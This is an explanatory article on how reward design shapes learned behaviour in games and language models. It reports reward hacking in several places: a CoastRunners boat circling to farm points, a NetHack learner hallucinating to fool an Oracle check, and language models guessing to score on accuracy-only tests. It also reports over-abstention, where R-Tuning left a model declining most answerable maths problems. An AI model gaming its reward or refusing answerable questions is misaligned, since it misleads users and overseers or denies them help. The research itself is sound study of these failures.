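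These extra decisive games come from weaker play. Each copy sets traps that a strong opponent can see through, and some backfire. Joshi considers this useful for training, because a learner needs some wins and losses to learn from. AlphaZero got them by choosing some of its moves partly at random, which also weakens play. In a 100-game match between the two methods, each set to give the same ratio of 1.38 in self-play, search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17. That is a lead of 70 Elo points, give or take about 50.

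Joshi predicts that better training games could cut the number needed from tens of millions to hundreds of thousands. He proposes a training schedule but didn't train a network with it, so his prediction is untested.

The method has had more success in Leela's odds bots, which play people on the website Lichess after giving up one or more pieces. Kaufman recounts in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the bots relied on contempt alone for their first year. Volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger. Kolby McGowan, one of the volunteers, explains in the same thread that a Leela network trains by playing a piece down against a network that imitates people, and that the two never swap colours. This lets the Leela network learn which moves people tend to miss. Search-contempt, added in February 2025, brought another large improvement.

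It has since changed as well, and part of each search now looks for the opponent's best replies in the normal way, to prevent blunders. Even so, McGowan says that if the program searches long enough, it eventually refutes its own tricks and stops trying them. Search-contempt isn't among the search methods listed for Leela's official release of August 2025.

In early 2026, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots, offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore one of them over 30 blitz games. The bot gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won by 20 points to 14. Participants could draw fairly easily because the bot usually allowed a repetition if it was still far behind.

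A draw score of 0, which makes a draw worth 0.5 points, would explain this. Suppose the bot expects to win 20% of games from some position, draw 15% and lose 65%. Playing on is then worth 0.275 points, so a repetition is a good result. If a draw were worth only 0.2, playing on would be worth 0.23 and the bot should avoid the repetition. The draw score might therefore matter much more here than it did between engines, because a human opponent leaves the bot real chances to win.

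### Changing which positions are draws

A third approach is to change the rules so that some positions that used to be draws become wins or losses. Unlike changing the value of a draw, this can change the result of perfect play.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch under nine altered sets of chess rules (*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, 2020). One set counted stalemate as a win instead of a draw. Stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check. For example, White may have a king on e6 and a pawn on e7, while Black has only a king on e8. If it is Black's turn, the game is a draw under the normal rules, but White wins under the altered ones.

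AlphaZero then played 10,000 games against itself under each set of rules at about one second per move, and 1,000 at about one minute per move. Making stalemate a win was one of the four changes that produced the most decisive games. At one second per move, it also raised White's score to 53.0%, from 51.8% in normal chess. At one minute, White scored 51.1%, compared with 50.8% in normal chess, a difference small enough that it could be luck.

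Stalemates accounted for 37.2% of the decisive games, but this figure overstates how many draws the new rule turned into wins. AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate, because both scored +1. Under every set of rules, including this one, the share of draws rose when AlphaZero had more time per move. Tomašev and colleagues take this as a sign that all these versions of chess may be draws with perfect play.

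Making stalemate a win helps whichever side is ahead, whereas the rule proposed in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) penalises only White. A game is normally drawn if the same position occurs three times. Under Qi's rule, White loses if it brings about the third occurrence, while Black can still draw that way. The rule is meant to reduce both draws and the advantage of moving first. When Qi penalised both sides for repetition, White's advantage grew, because Black relies more on repetition to save bad positions.

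Qi tested the rule by having Stockfish play itself from 100 openings in seven setups. The setups differed in how many half-moves each side searched ahead and in contempt, a setting that makes Stockfish avoid draws when positive.

| Setups | White's search | Contempt for White and Black | Effect of the new rule on wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Same depth as Black's | A: 0, 0; B: +50, −50 | Black's rose more than White's |
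| C, D | Two half-moves deeper | C: 0, 0; D: +50, −50 | Black's rose noticeably |
| E, F, G | Two half-moves shallower | E: +50, 0; F: 0, 0; G: −50, 0 | Both sides' rose |

Qi reports that the new rule reduced the draw rate but gives neither the rates nor the number of games, so the size of the effect is unclear. He puts the usual draw rate at 65–75% among elite players and up to 95% among top engines. White's extra wins in the last three setups are surprising because the rule only takes an option away from White. Qi's explanation is that a weaker White has to enter complicated positions instead of repeating moves, and sometimes wins them.

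Qi's contempt settings may have had no effect. Qi cites Stockfish 18, but Stockfish's developers removed the contempt option in 2021. Unless Qi restored it, setups A and B would be identical, as would C and D, and so would E, F and G. That would fit Qi's finding that the last three gave similar results.

Stockfish also didn't choose its moves using the new scores. Qi's program removed any move by White that would complete a repetition. White's search could still treat a future repetition as a way to save a bad position, even though the program would remove that move when the game reached it. Qi thinks this makes little difference.

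Qi also put the rule into training by building a new engine that scored White's repetitions as −1 and training it on more than two million games against itself. The engine rated White's starting advantage at about 0.01 pawns, compared with about 0.22 under the normal rules. However, Stockfish also gives roughly 0.22 for the starting position, so the comparison may be between two different engines. Qi describes the new engine as still immature next to Stockfish, and a weak engine could rate the opening as equal just because it can't make use of the first move.

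Qi also compared a network trained under the normal rules with one trained under the new rule, on about 10,000 positions where the normal-rules network played a repetition. The new-rule network rated these positions only 0.012 pawns worse for White on average. If that estimate is right, White usually had another move nearly as good as repeating.

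## What happens when points or margins are rewarded instead of the result?

Most of the learners described so far were rewarded for wins, losses and draws. Many games also keep a running score, such as territory in Go or points in a video game, and a designer can reward that score instead of the result or alongside it. Learning from points is usually faster because they come more often than results and carry more information. But the strategy that collects the most points may not be the one that wins.

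### Go programs that win by half a point

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. At the end, each player gets a point for every place they occupy or surround. White also gets a bonus called *komi*, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. The half point rules out draws, so there are only two results, and the best strategy is the same whatever scores are given to wins and losses, as long as a win scores more than a loss.

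A program that maximises its chance of winning can play in ways that look strange. It may sensibly give up ten points of a 20-point lead to end a fight that could go wrong. It may also give up points for no benefit. If every reasonable move wins 99.9% of the time, its objective doesn't favour the moves that keep its lead, and it often ends up winning by half a point.

Ignoring the margin does more harm in handicap games, where the stronger player starts far behind. If every move has about a 1% chance of winning, the differences between moves are smaller than the errors in the program's estimates, so it chooses almost at random. Those estimates also come from games against equally strong opponents, so they barely reflect the value of staying close until a weaker opponent makes mistakes.

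Adding a small reward for the margin fixes both problems but has a drawback. The made-up example below compares two moves when a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and each point of the margin as 0.002.

| Move | Chance of winning | Average margin | Chance of winning plus 0.002 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | 1.5 points | 0.993 |
| Ambitious | 97% | 20 points | 1.010 |

The program now plays the ambitious move and loses two more games in every hundred. The reward per point acts as an exchange rate, much like the draw value. At 0.002, five points of margin are worth one percentage point of winning chances. Below about 0.0011, the safe move earns more reward. With no upper limit on the reward, an extra 100 points at the 0.002 rate would be worth a fifth of a win, so it makes sense for the reward to level off at large margins.

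### Two uses of the score in KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that learns by self-play, starting from random moves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how it uses the final score as a prediction target. AlphaZero's network learned to predict only who would win, so each game gave it one noisy yes-or-no answer to learn from. KataGo's network also predicts the final margin and the final owner of every place on the board. On a full-sized board, predicting ownership adds 361 answers per game.

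These predictions help with credit assignment. Suppose the network loses a game because it misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't identify which part of the board it misjudged. With the ownership predictions, the large errors are all in that corner, so training can correct the network's evaluation there. Wu found that the extra predictions made learning noticeably more efficient, even late in training, when the network must already have been good at evaluating the board.

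KataGo also uses the score in its objective, giving some weight to the expected margin as well as the chance of winning when it chooses moves. Only this second use can change which strategy is best, because a network could predict every point on the board while the program still chose moves only to maximize its chance of winning.

It is hard to say how much including the margin in the objective adds to KataGo's strength. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a Jane Street blog post by KataGo's author, reports that including the margin sped up learning for as long as the tests ran and let the program play reasonable handicap games without any special method. *Updates and a New Run*, another Jane Street post, adds that other programs trained in AlphaZero's style don't handle such games well. Neither post gives a figure for the margin alone. KataGo passed the strength of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's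 version of AlphaZero, with about 1.4 years of processor time instead of 74, but many improvements together produced that fiftyfold reduction.

The result surprised some Go programmers, because experience with earlier search programs suggested that playing for points weakened a program. In a mailing-list reply titled *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Sheppard (2019) objected that this account "glosses over important nuances", since many techniques that helped those programs also help neural networks. KataGo has since replaced ELF and Leela Zero, another open-source copy of AlphaZero's method, as the usual free program for playing and analysing Go.

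### SAI and the changing komi

SAI, another Go program, takes the margin into account without rewarding points directly. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, had the network predict the chance of winning at every possible komi, using an S-shaped curve with two parameters. If a player receives $x$ extra points, its chance of winning is

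$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha + x)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ estimates the player's lead in points, and $\beta$ measures how settled the game is. The network needs games at more than one komi to learn this curve, so during self-play the program sometimes branches off from an uneven position and plays on with a different komi.

The program can then estimate how well a move would do if its lead were smaller. In this made-up example, one move gives the program a large but uncertain lead, and the other gives it a small, secure one.

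| Move leads to | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Chance of winning | Chance with 5 points fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, unsettled lead | 10 | 0.5 | 99.3% | 92.4% |
| Small, settled lead | 3 | 2 | 99.8% | 1.8% |

A program that maximises its real chance of winning picks the small lead. If it evaluates positions as though its score were five points lower, it picks the large lead, which reduces its real chance of winning by half a percentage point in this example. Like a reward for points, this method therefore trades some chance of winning for a larger margin.

 

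*SAI* (2019) reports a match on a nine-by-nine board in May 2019 against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur ranked 7-dan. SAI won the first three games as White, with komi of 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5. It lost the fourth at 1.5, then won the fifth as Black with a komi of 13.5. The developers put the fair komi on this board at about 7, so SAI started roughly six points behind in each of the last two games. Five games against one person can't establish how much the komi curve helped, but a program trained only at 7.5 couldn't have taken the changes into account.

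### Reward clipping in Atari games

Atari video games are a common test for reinforcement learners, and their points vary widely in size. DQN, a deep Q-network that DeepMind published in 2015, used the same settings for every game. To make that possible, its designers limited every reward to the range from −1 to +1, a method called *reward clipping*.

Clipping makes large and small rewards equal. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600. After clipping, each is worth 1, so the learner maximises how often it scores rather than how much, and prefers two pellets to a ghost.

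Clipping would also have removed the differences between the three sets of scores in Fogel's experiment. His loss-heavy scores {+1, −10, 0} and win-heavy scores {+10, −1, 0} would both become {+1, −1, 0}, so all three sets would have a draw value of 1/2.

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values that the network is learning to predict. The network outputs a normalised value $n(s)$, and the program converts it back to points:

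$$V(s) = \sigma\,n(s) + \mu$$

A large new reward changes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ used for normalisation, which would change the estimated value of every position. Suppose $\mu$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 10, so a normalised output of 3 means 30 points. If $\mu$ rises to 20 and $\sigma$ to 40, the same output would mean 140 points. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time, so that the output becomes 0.25 and the position is still worth 30 points.

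Rescaling matters because the size of the rewards disproportionately affects the size of the network's updates. Doubling the values to be learned quadruples the updates to the lower layers, since both the errors and the last layer's weights double. With raw rewards, updates differ so much between games that no single step size can suit them all. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical update size in each of 57 games. For the middle 95% of games, these sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art.

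### How the learners' behaviour changed

With Pop-Art, the learner could tell a ghost from a pellet, and it began to hunt ghosts. These are the scores in four of the games:

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art, no clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
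| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

Learning from the true points didn't always lead to a higher score. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art learner quickly shot down a mothership, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped learner ignored the mothership and shot at everything else that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame discounting, which made both learners maximise points over roughly the next dozen seconds instead of the whole game.

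Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and human play scores 100%, its median advantage was 0.4 percentage points, but a few very large gains raised the mean to 34 points.

### Stability and the objective

Clipping keeps the updates to a manageable size, but it also changes what the learner is trained to maximise. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) provide a way to separate these two effects in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*. They trained one network to play all 57 games, with and without clipping, and with and without Pop-Art. The table gives the median score across the games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human's score. "Human starts" means the test games began from positions that people had reached.

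| Learner | Clipped, random starts | Clipped, human starts | Raw rewards, random starts | Raw rewards, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | 59.7% | 28.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| With Pop-Art | 110.7% | 101.5% | 107.0% | 93.7% |

Without Pop-Art, removing the clipping wiped out nearly all learning in at least half the games. With Pop-Art, it lowered the median by less than four points from random starts. Most of the collapse was therefore due to unstable updates, not to the raw points being a worse objective. (The paper's text gives the medians as 110% with clipping and 101% without, but its table has 107.0% for the second figure.)

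Reward size matters even more when games share a network, because the games with large rewards dominate the updates. In Crazy Climber, the running mean rose above 2,500, while in Bowling it never passed 15. Hessel and colleagues also tried giving each game its own value output without rescaling. This did slightly worse than the original learner, so the gain came from the rescaling and not from the larger network.

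Clipping may still have an advantage of its own. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) trained a separate learner for each game and averaged eight runs. Clipping did significantly better than Pop-Art overall, although Pop-Art did much better in several games, including Centipede. Since Pop-Art already handles the scale of rewards, Hessel and colleagues suggest that counting rewards is a good objective in many Atari games. Clipping may also change how much a learner explores and how much risk it takes.

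In other games, clipping hides reward information that the learner needs. Schaul and colleagues name Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve. They also describe a problem with raw points in Asterix, where the score counter has only six digits. When the score passes 999,999, the counter resets and the learner receives a reward of about minus one million, so the best strategy is to stop scoring just before the reset. Pop-Art adapted so quickly to these large negative rewards that the learner's play repeatedly collapsed.

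Newer systems no longer need to clip rewards. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), predicts large values on a roughly logarithmic scale and then converts the predictions back. A reward of 25 becomes about 3.3 and one of 1,600 about 7.4, so the errors stay small but the learner can still distinguish the two rewards. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games.

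### The boat that didn't finish the race

In CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress or finishing. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a learner that OpenAI trained on those points. The boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

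Points are a fair measure of how well a person is racing, because people are already trying to finish and hit targets on the way. The learner had no such aim. The targets kept reappearing, so it could collect points indefinitely, and finishing would only have ended that.

A bonus for finishing might not have been enough. Suppose the targets on the whole course are worth 4,000 points and the lagoon yields 300 points every eight seconds. Circling for a five-minute session would earn 11,250 points, so the bonus would have to exceed 7,250 points for finishing to score more. With no time limit and no discounting, no bonus would be large enough. Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem, as it would have for the bicycle that learned to ride in circles.

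Clipping the rewards to stabilise learning wouldn't have helped either. The boat's behaviour was a good solution to the task the points defined, so more stable learning would probably have produced it sooner.

### Rewards that evolve in Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) used points during learning but judged the points by whether they led to wins. Their learners played a version of Capture the Flag based on the video game Quake III. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting area. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

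A win or loss after five minutes says very little about thousands of separate actions. Each learner therefore had its own rewards for events such as picking up a flag, capturing it or tagging an opponent. If event $k$ happens $n_k$ times and has weight $w_k$, the learner's total reward is

$$R = \sum_k w_k\,n_k$$

Each learner used reinforcement learning to maximise its own $R$. An outer evolutionary process compared the 30 learners by how often they won. A learner that was clearly weaker than another copied both the network and the weights of the stronger one, with small random changes to the weights. The same process tuned settings such as the step size.

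The outer level protects against the CoastRunners problem because it selects the point weights by match wins. If a learner's weights make it worthwhile to keep picking up flags without capturing any, it will earn a high $R$ but lose its matches, and a better learner's weights will replace its own. The points therefore only have to be useful for learning.

The trained learners reached an Elo rating of about 1,600, compared with about 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. Learners that trained by self-play with only the match result as a reward did much worse. Fixed points for game events helped, but the full system did better still. That last gap doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved weights, because the full system also evolved its learning settings and had a more elaborate network.

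The protection is expensive. Each match gives the outer level only one noisy result, and the learners played hundreds of thousands of matches.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now help design rewards. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions in code for simulated robots. A reinforcement learner trained on each one, and GPT-4 then revised the code based on the results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. As in Capture the Flag, the learner trains on a detailed reward, which is adjusted using a separate measure of success, but a language model proposes changes more intelligently than random mutation does.

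In *R\**, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) use a language model to evolve the structure of the reward function and a separate step to set the size of each term. This seems sensible, since a model may correctly include a reward for tagging an opponent without giving a reliable answer on whether a tag should earn a tenth as much as a capture or half as much.

In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues showed a language model pairs of messages from NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, and asked which message was the better sign for the player. They turned its preferences into a reward. A learner trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. *MaestroMotif* (2025), by Klissarov and colleagues, extends the method to separate skills, each with its own reward based on a plain-language description.

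*Motif* also describes a risk of combining rewards. In one task, a learner received the language model's reward as well as a reward for reaching a character called the Oracle. It found that eating something that caused hallucinations could make another creature look like the Oracle, and the program then counted the task as done. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because it came from the two rewards together.

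### When are extra rewards worth the risk?

Frequent rewards help most when a beginner would otherwise receive no signal. If a boat moving at random finishes the race once in 10,000 attempts but hits a target in half of them, it can start learning thousands of attempts sooner when targets are rewarded. The case for rewarding points is weaker in self-play Go, because even a game between two random players has a winner, which gives the learner a signal, though a noisy one.

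The size of the extra rewards matters too. Kalles, in *On Measuring the Impact of Human Actions in the Machine Learning*, trained players of a small board game with 100 for a win and −100 for a loss, plus a reward for having more pawns than the opponent. The pawn reward ranged from −1 to 1 in one version and from −100 to 100 in another. Progress was erratic with the small reward and clearer with the large one, and Kalles concluded that the reward for pawns should match their likely effect on the result. This is weak evidence, because each version had only one run of about 50,000 games. A pawn reward as large as the reward for a win could also teach a player to keep its pawns instead of trying to win.

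A designer can avoid this risk and still use the information in the points by training the network to predict them, as KataGo does with ownership, without changing the objective. If the points must be part of the reward, selecting learners by their results, as in Capture the Flag, at least removes those that collect points but lose.

A reward for the result alone is harder to earn in unintended ways, but only if the program can detect the result reliably. In Go and chess, the rules determine who has won, so a learner facing an independent opponent can improve its results only by beating that opponent more often. In NetHack, someone had to write a test for whether the learner had reached the Oracle, and the test was wrong in a case its author probably never considered.

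## What do these results say about scoring language models?

A language model asked a factual question can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer by saying "I don't know", which researchers call *abstaining*. When a test or training procedure gives each of these a score, a correct answer corresponds to a win, a wrong answer to a loss and abstaining to a draw.

A language model that can abstain on any question is most like a chess player who can force a draw by checking forever. Abstaining guarantees the model the draw value, and answering puts that score at risk. The model should answer if its chance of being right is greater than the draw value.

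### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The draw value, here the score for abstaining, is then 0, so a model should answer however unlikely it is to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models still produce *hallucinations*, plausible statements that are false. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a random guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing averages about 1/365 of a point, while abstaining always gets 0. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer.

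Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a false statement.

Even if a test plays no part in training, its scores affect which models and methods survive, because developers keep the ones that do best on it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini, so a developer who went by accuracy would pick it. But o4-mini gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer mistakes because it often abstains.

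Judging models only by accuracy can also lead a developer to reject a method that reduces mistakes. In the 2026 version, four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered each question twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. This reduced both mistakes and accuracy.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. Kalai and colleagues also describe a separate cause. In the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, it can't reliably learn facts that appear only once in that text, such as an obscure person's birthday.

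### A penalty that sets the threshold

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and stating it in the question. A correct answer then scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. These scores make the draw value equal to the threshold:

$$v = \frac{0 + \frac{t}{1-t}}{1 + \frac{t}{1-t}} = t$$

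A model should therefore answer only when its confidence is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering, so it should answer. One that is 70% sure averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which would put it at two thirds. The 2026 version has 3.)

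| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 80% sure | Average score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

A designer can get the same thresholds by rewarding abstention instead of penalising wrong answers. Scores of {1, 0, 0.75} have the same draw value as {1, −3, 0}, so they favour the same answers. The choice does affect averages over several thresholds. With penalties, one wrong answer at $t = 0.9$ cancels nine correct ones, so the strictest threshold can dominate the average. Rewarding abstention keeps every score between 0 and 1.

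### Changing the score for "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, came close to running the comparison that Fogel's published results lack. They kept the scores for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1, changed only the score for abstaining, and reported how often each outcome occurred. The learner was Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, which they trained with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. It could consult retrieved documents. The results on CRAG's test questions were as follows, with some of the percentages worked out from the others:

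| Score for abstaining | Draw value | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model almost stopped abstaining when abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer. As the draw value rose, the model gave fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones. The best strategies must follow the same pattern.

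Wei and colleagues conclude that a score of 0 for abstaining works best and that +0.5 makes the model abstain too much. But they judge the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which itself assumes a draw value of 1/2. If an abstention is worth 0.75 of a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 scores slightly higher, at 75.8 points per 100 questions against 74.6.

Raising the score for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 removed 6.1 correct answers and 3.6 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 63% of the lost answers were correct. Abstaining on those questions is worthwhile if an answer needs a 75% chance of being correct, but not if it needs only 50%. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 removed 1.1 correct answers and 7.5 wrong ones, so only about 13% of the lost answers were correct. That is below even a 25% threshold, so the model trained with −0.5 was still guessing too often for its own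 scores. These are net changes between separately trained models, and a gap of about one point could be due to chance.

The model trained with a score of 0 also had trouble with harder questions. On MuSiQue, where each question takes several steps of reasoning, it answered 15.0% of questions correctly and 15.9% wrongly, so it would have scored slightly better by abstaining on every question.

### Models that abstain too often

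Training can also make a model abstain too often. Wei and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to some questions. In their version, these were the questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model abstained 91.3% of the time and got only 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model. The model trained with a score of 0 for abstaining got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%. R-Tuning doesn't penalize mistakes, so its failure shows a risk of teaching abstention in general rather than a risk of heavy penalties.

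Reinforcement learning can fail in a similar way. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a finding by Che and colleagues that models trained with abstention as an option can end up always abstaining. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right and loses 9 points for each mistake. Answering every question averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points, so if the model can't yet tell which questions it will get right, it does best to abstain on all of them. Once it always abstains, every attempt in a GRPO group gets the same score and the model stops learning, like the tic-tac-toe player that always draws.

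Starting with a smaller penalty for mistakes might avoid this, because the model could learn to recognise the questions it can answer before the penalty increased. The final penalty would still determine how confident the model should be before it answers.

### When confidence is wrong

The rule for answering depends on an accurate estimate of the model's chance of being right. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of its answers, but only 60% of them are correct. With a threshold of 0.75, it will follow the rule by answering every question, yet average −0.6 per question. Researchers call a model *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

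Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give a confidence $q$ with every answer. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence gets −0.01. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the average reward is highest when the model states $q = p$, and it is then

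$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This grows with $p$, so the model is also rewarded for giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other measures of error lack this property. If the designer replaces the Brier score with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better with a deliberately wrong answer and zero confidence, which scores 0.

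Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. With the new reward, 62.1% of its answers were correct, compared with 63.0% under ordinary training for correctness. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under ordinary training. On six other question sets the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46, so calibration carried over only partly.

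Stated confidence also helps answer the objection that no single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. If a model reports its confidence reliably, each user can set a different threshold without retraining it, much as Leela Chess Zero can apply a new draw value to its predictions of wins, draws and losses.

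### Telling the model the penalty

Another way to serve several uses with one model is to state the threshold in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, so that the model can adjust how cautiously it answers. In the 2026 version, the four leading models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

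Smaller models responded to how the option to abstain was worded, but barely to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. A rate of 91% leaves little room to rise, but a higher threshold didn't make the models abstain more without the line either, when the rate was much lower.

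Training on thresholds only partly helped. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, one of these models, to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5. At 0.3, a threshold it hadn't trained on, it should have answered more, but it answered only 17%. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but asking for a reply of a few words raised this to over 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but asking for a short reply raised its answer rate in the same way.

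In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also put the threshold into the reward. They trained Qwen3-14B with $1-t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which again gives a draw value of $t$. The changes they tried brought no consistent improvement. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might do better.

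It worked better to leave the model unchanged and train a separate program to decide which of its answers to show. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this program showed 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler filter based on the model's own confidence showed only 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On another set, NQ-Open, the program also beat the filter but did worse than showing no answers at all.

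Moon found a similar weakness in a filter that showed an answer only if the model's adjusted confidence was above the threshold. When Moon adjusted the confidence using TriviaQA and applied the filter to questions about more obscure subjects, the filter did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than always abstaining. Separating the answer from the decision to show it makes the threshold easy to change, but the confidence still has to be accurate for the questions people ask.

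### Who decides whether an answer is right?

The parallel with games is weakest in how results are judged. The rules of tic-tac-toe determine who has won, but often no rule determines whether a language model's answer is correct. A program that looks for an exact match may reject a correct answer because of its wording. A second language model can recognise a correct answer in different wordings, but it also makes mistakes.

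Moon compared a language model grader and a text-matching program with carefully checked labels on 240 replies. The language model agreed with 97.1% of the labels, and the program with 83.8%. Even abstentions were hard to recognise, because many replies avoided the question without saying so. For one model, two ways of counting abstentions gave rates of 20% and 1%.

Grading errors also move the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 but the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns the point with probability $p + 0.2(1-p)$, which exceeds 0.75 when $p$ exceeds about 0.69. The model should therefore answer more often than the designer intended. A grader that rejects correct answers has the opposite effect.

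Longer answers may not fit into three outcomes. A biography with one wrong date among 50 correct facts isn't simply right or wrong. If any mistake makes it a loss, the scoring favors writing as little as possible. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that a model can express doubt in other ways, such as leaving out an uncertain detail or asking what the user meant.

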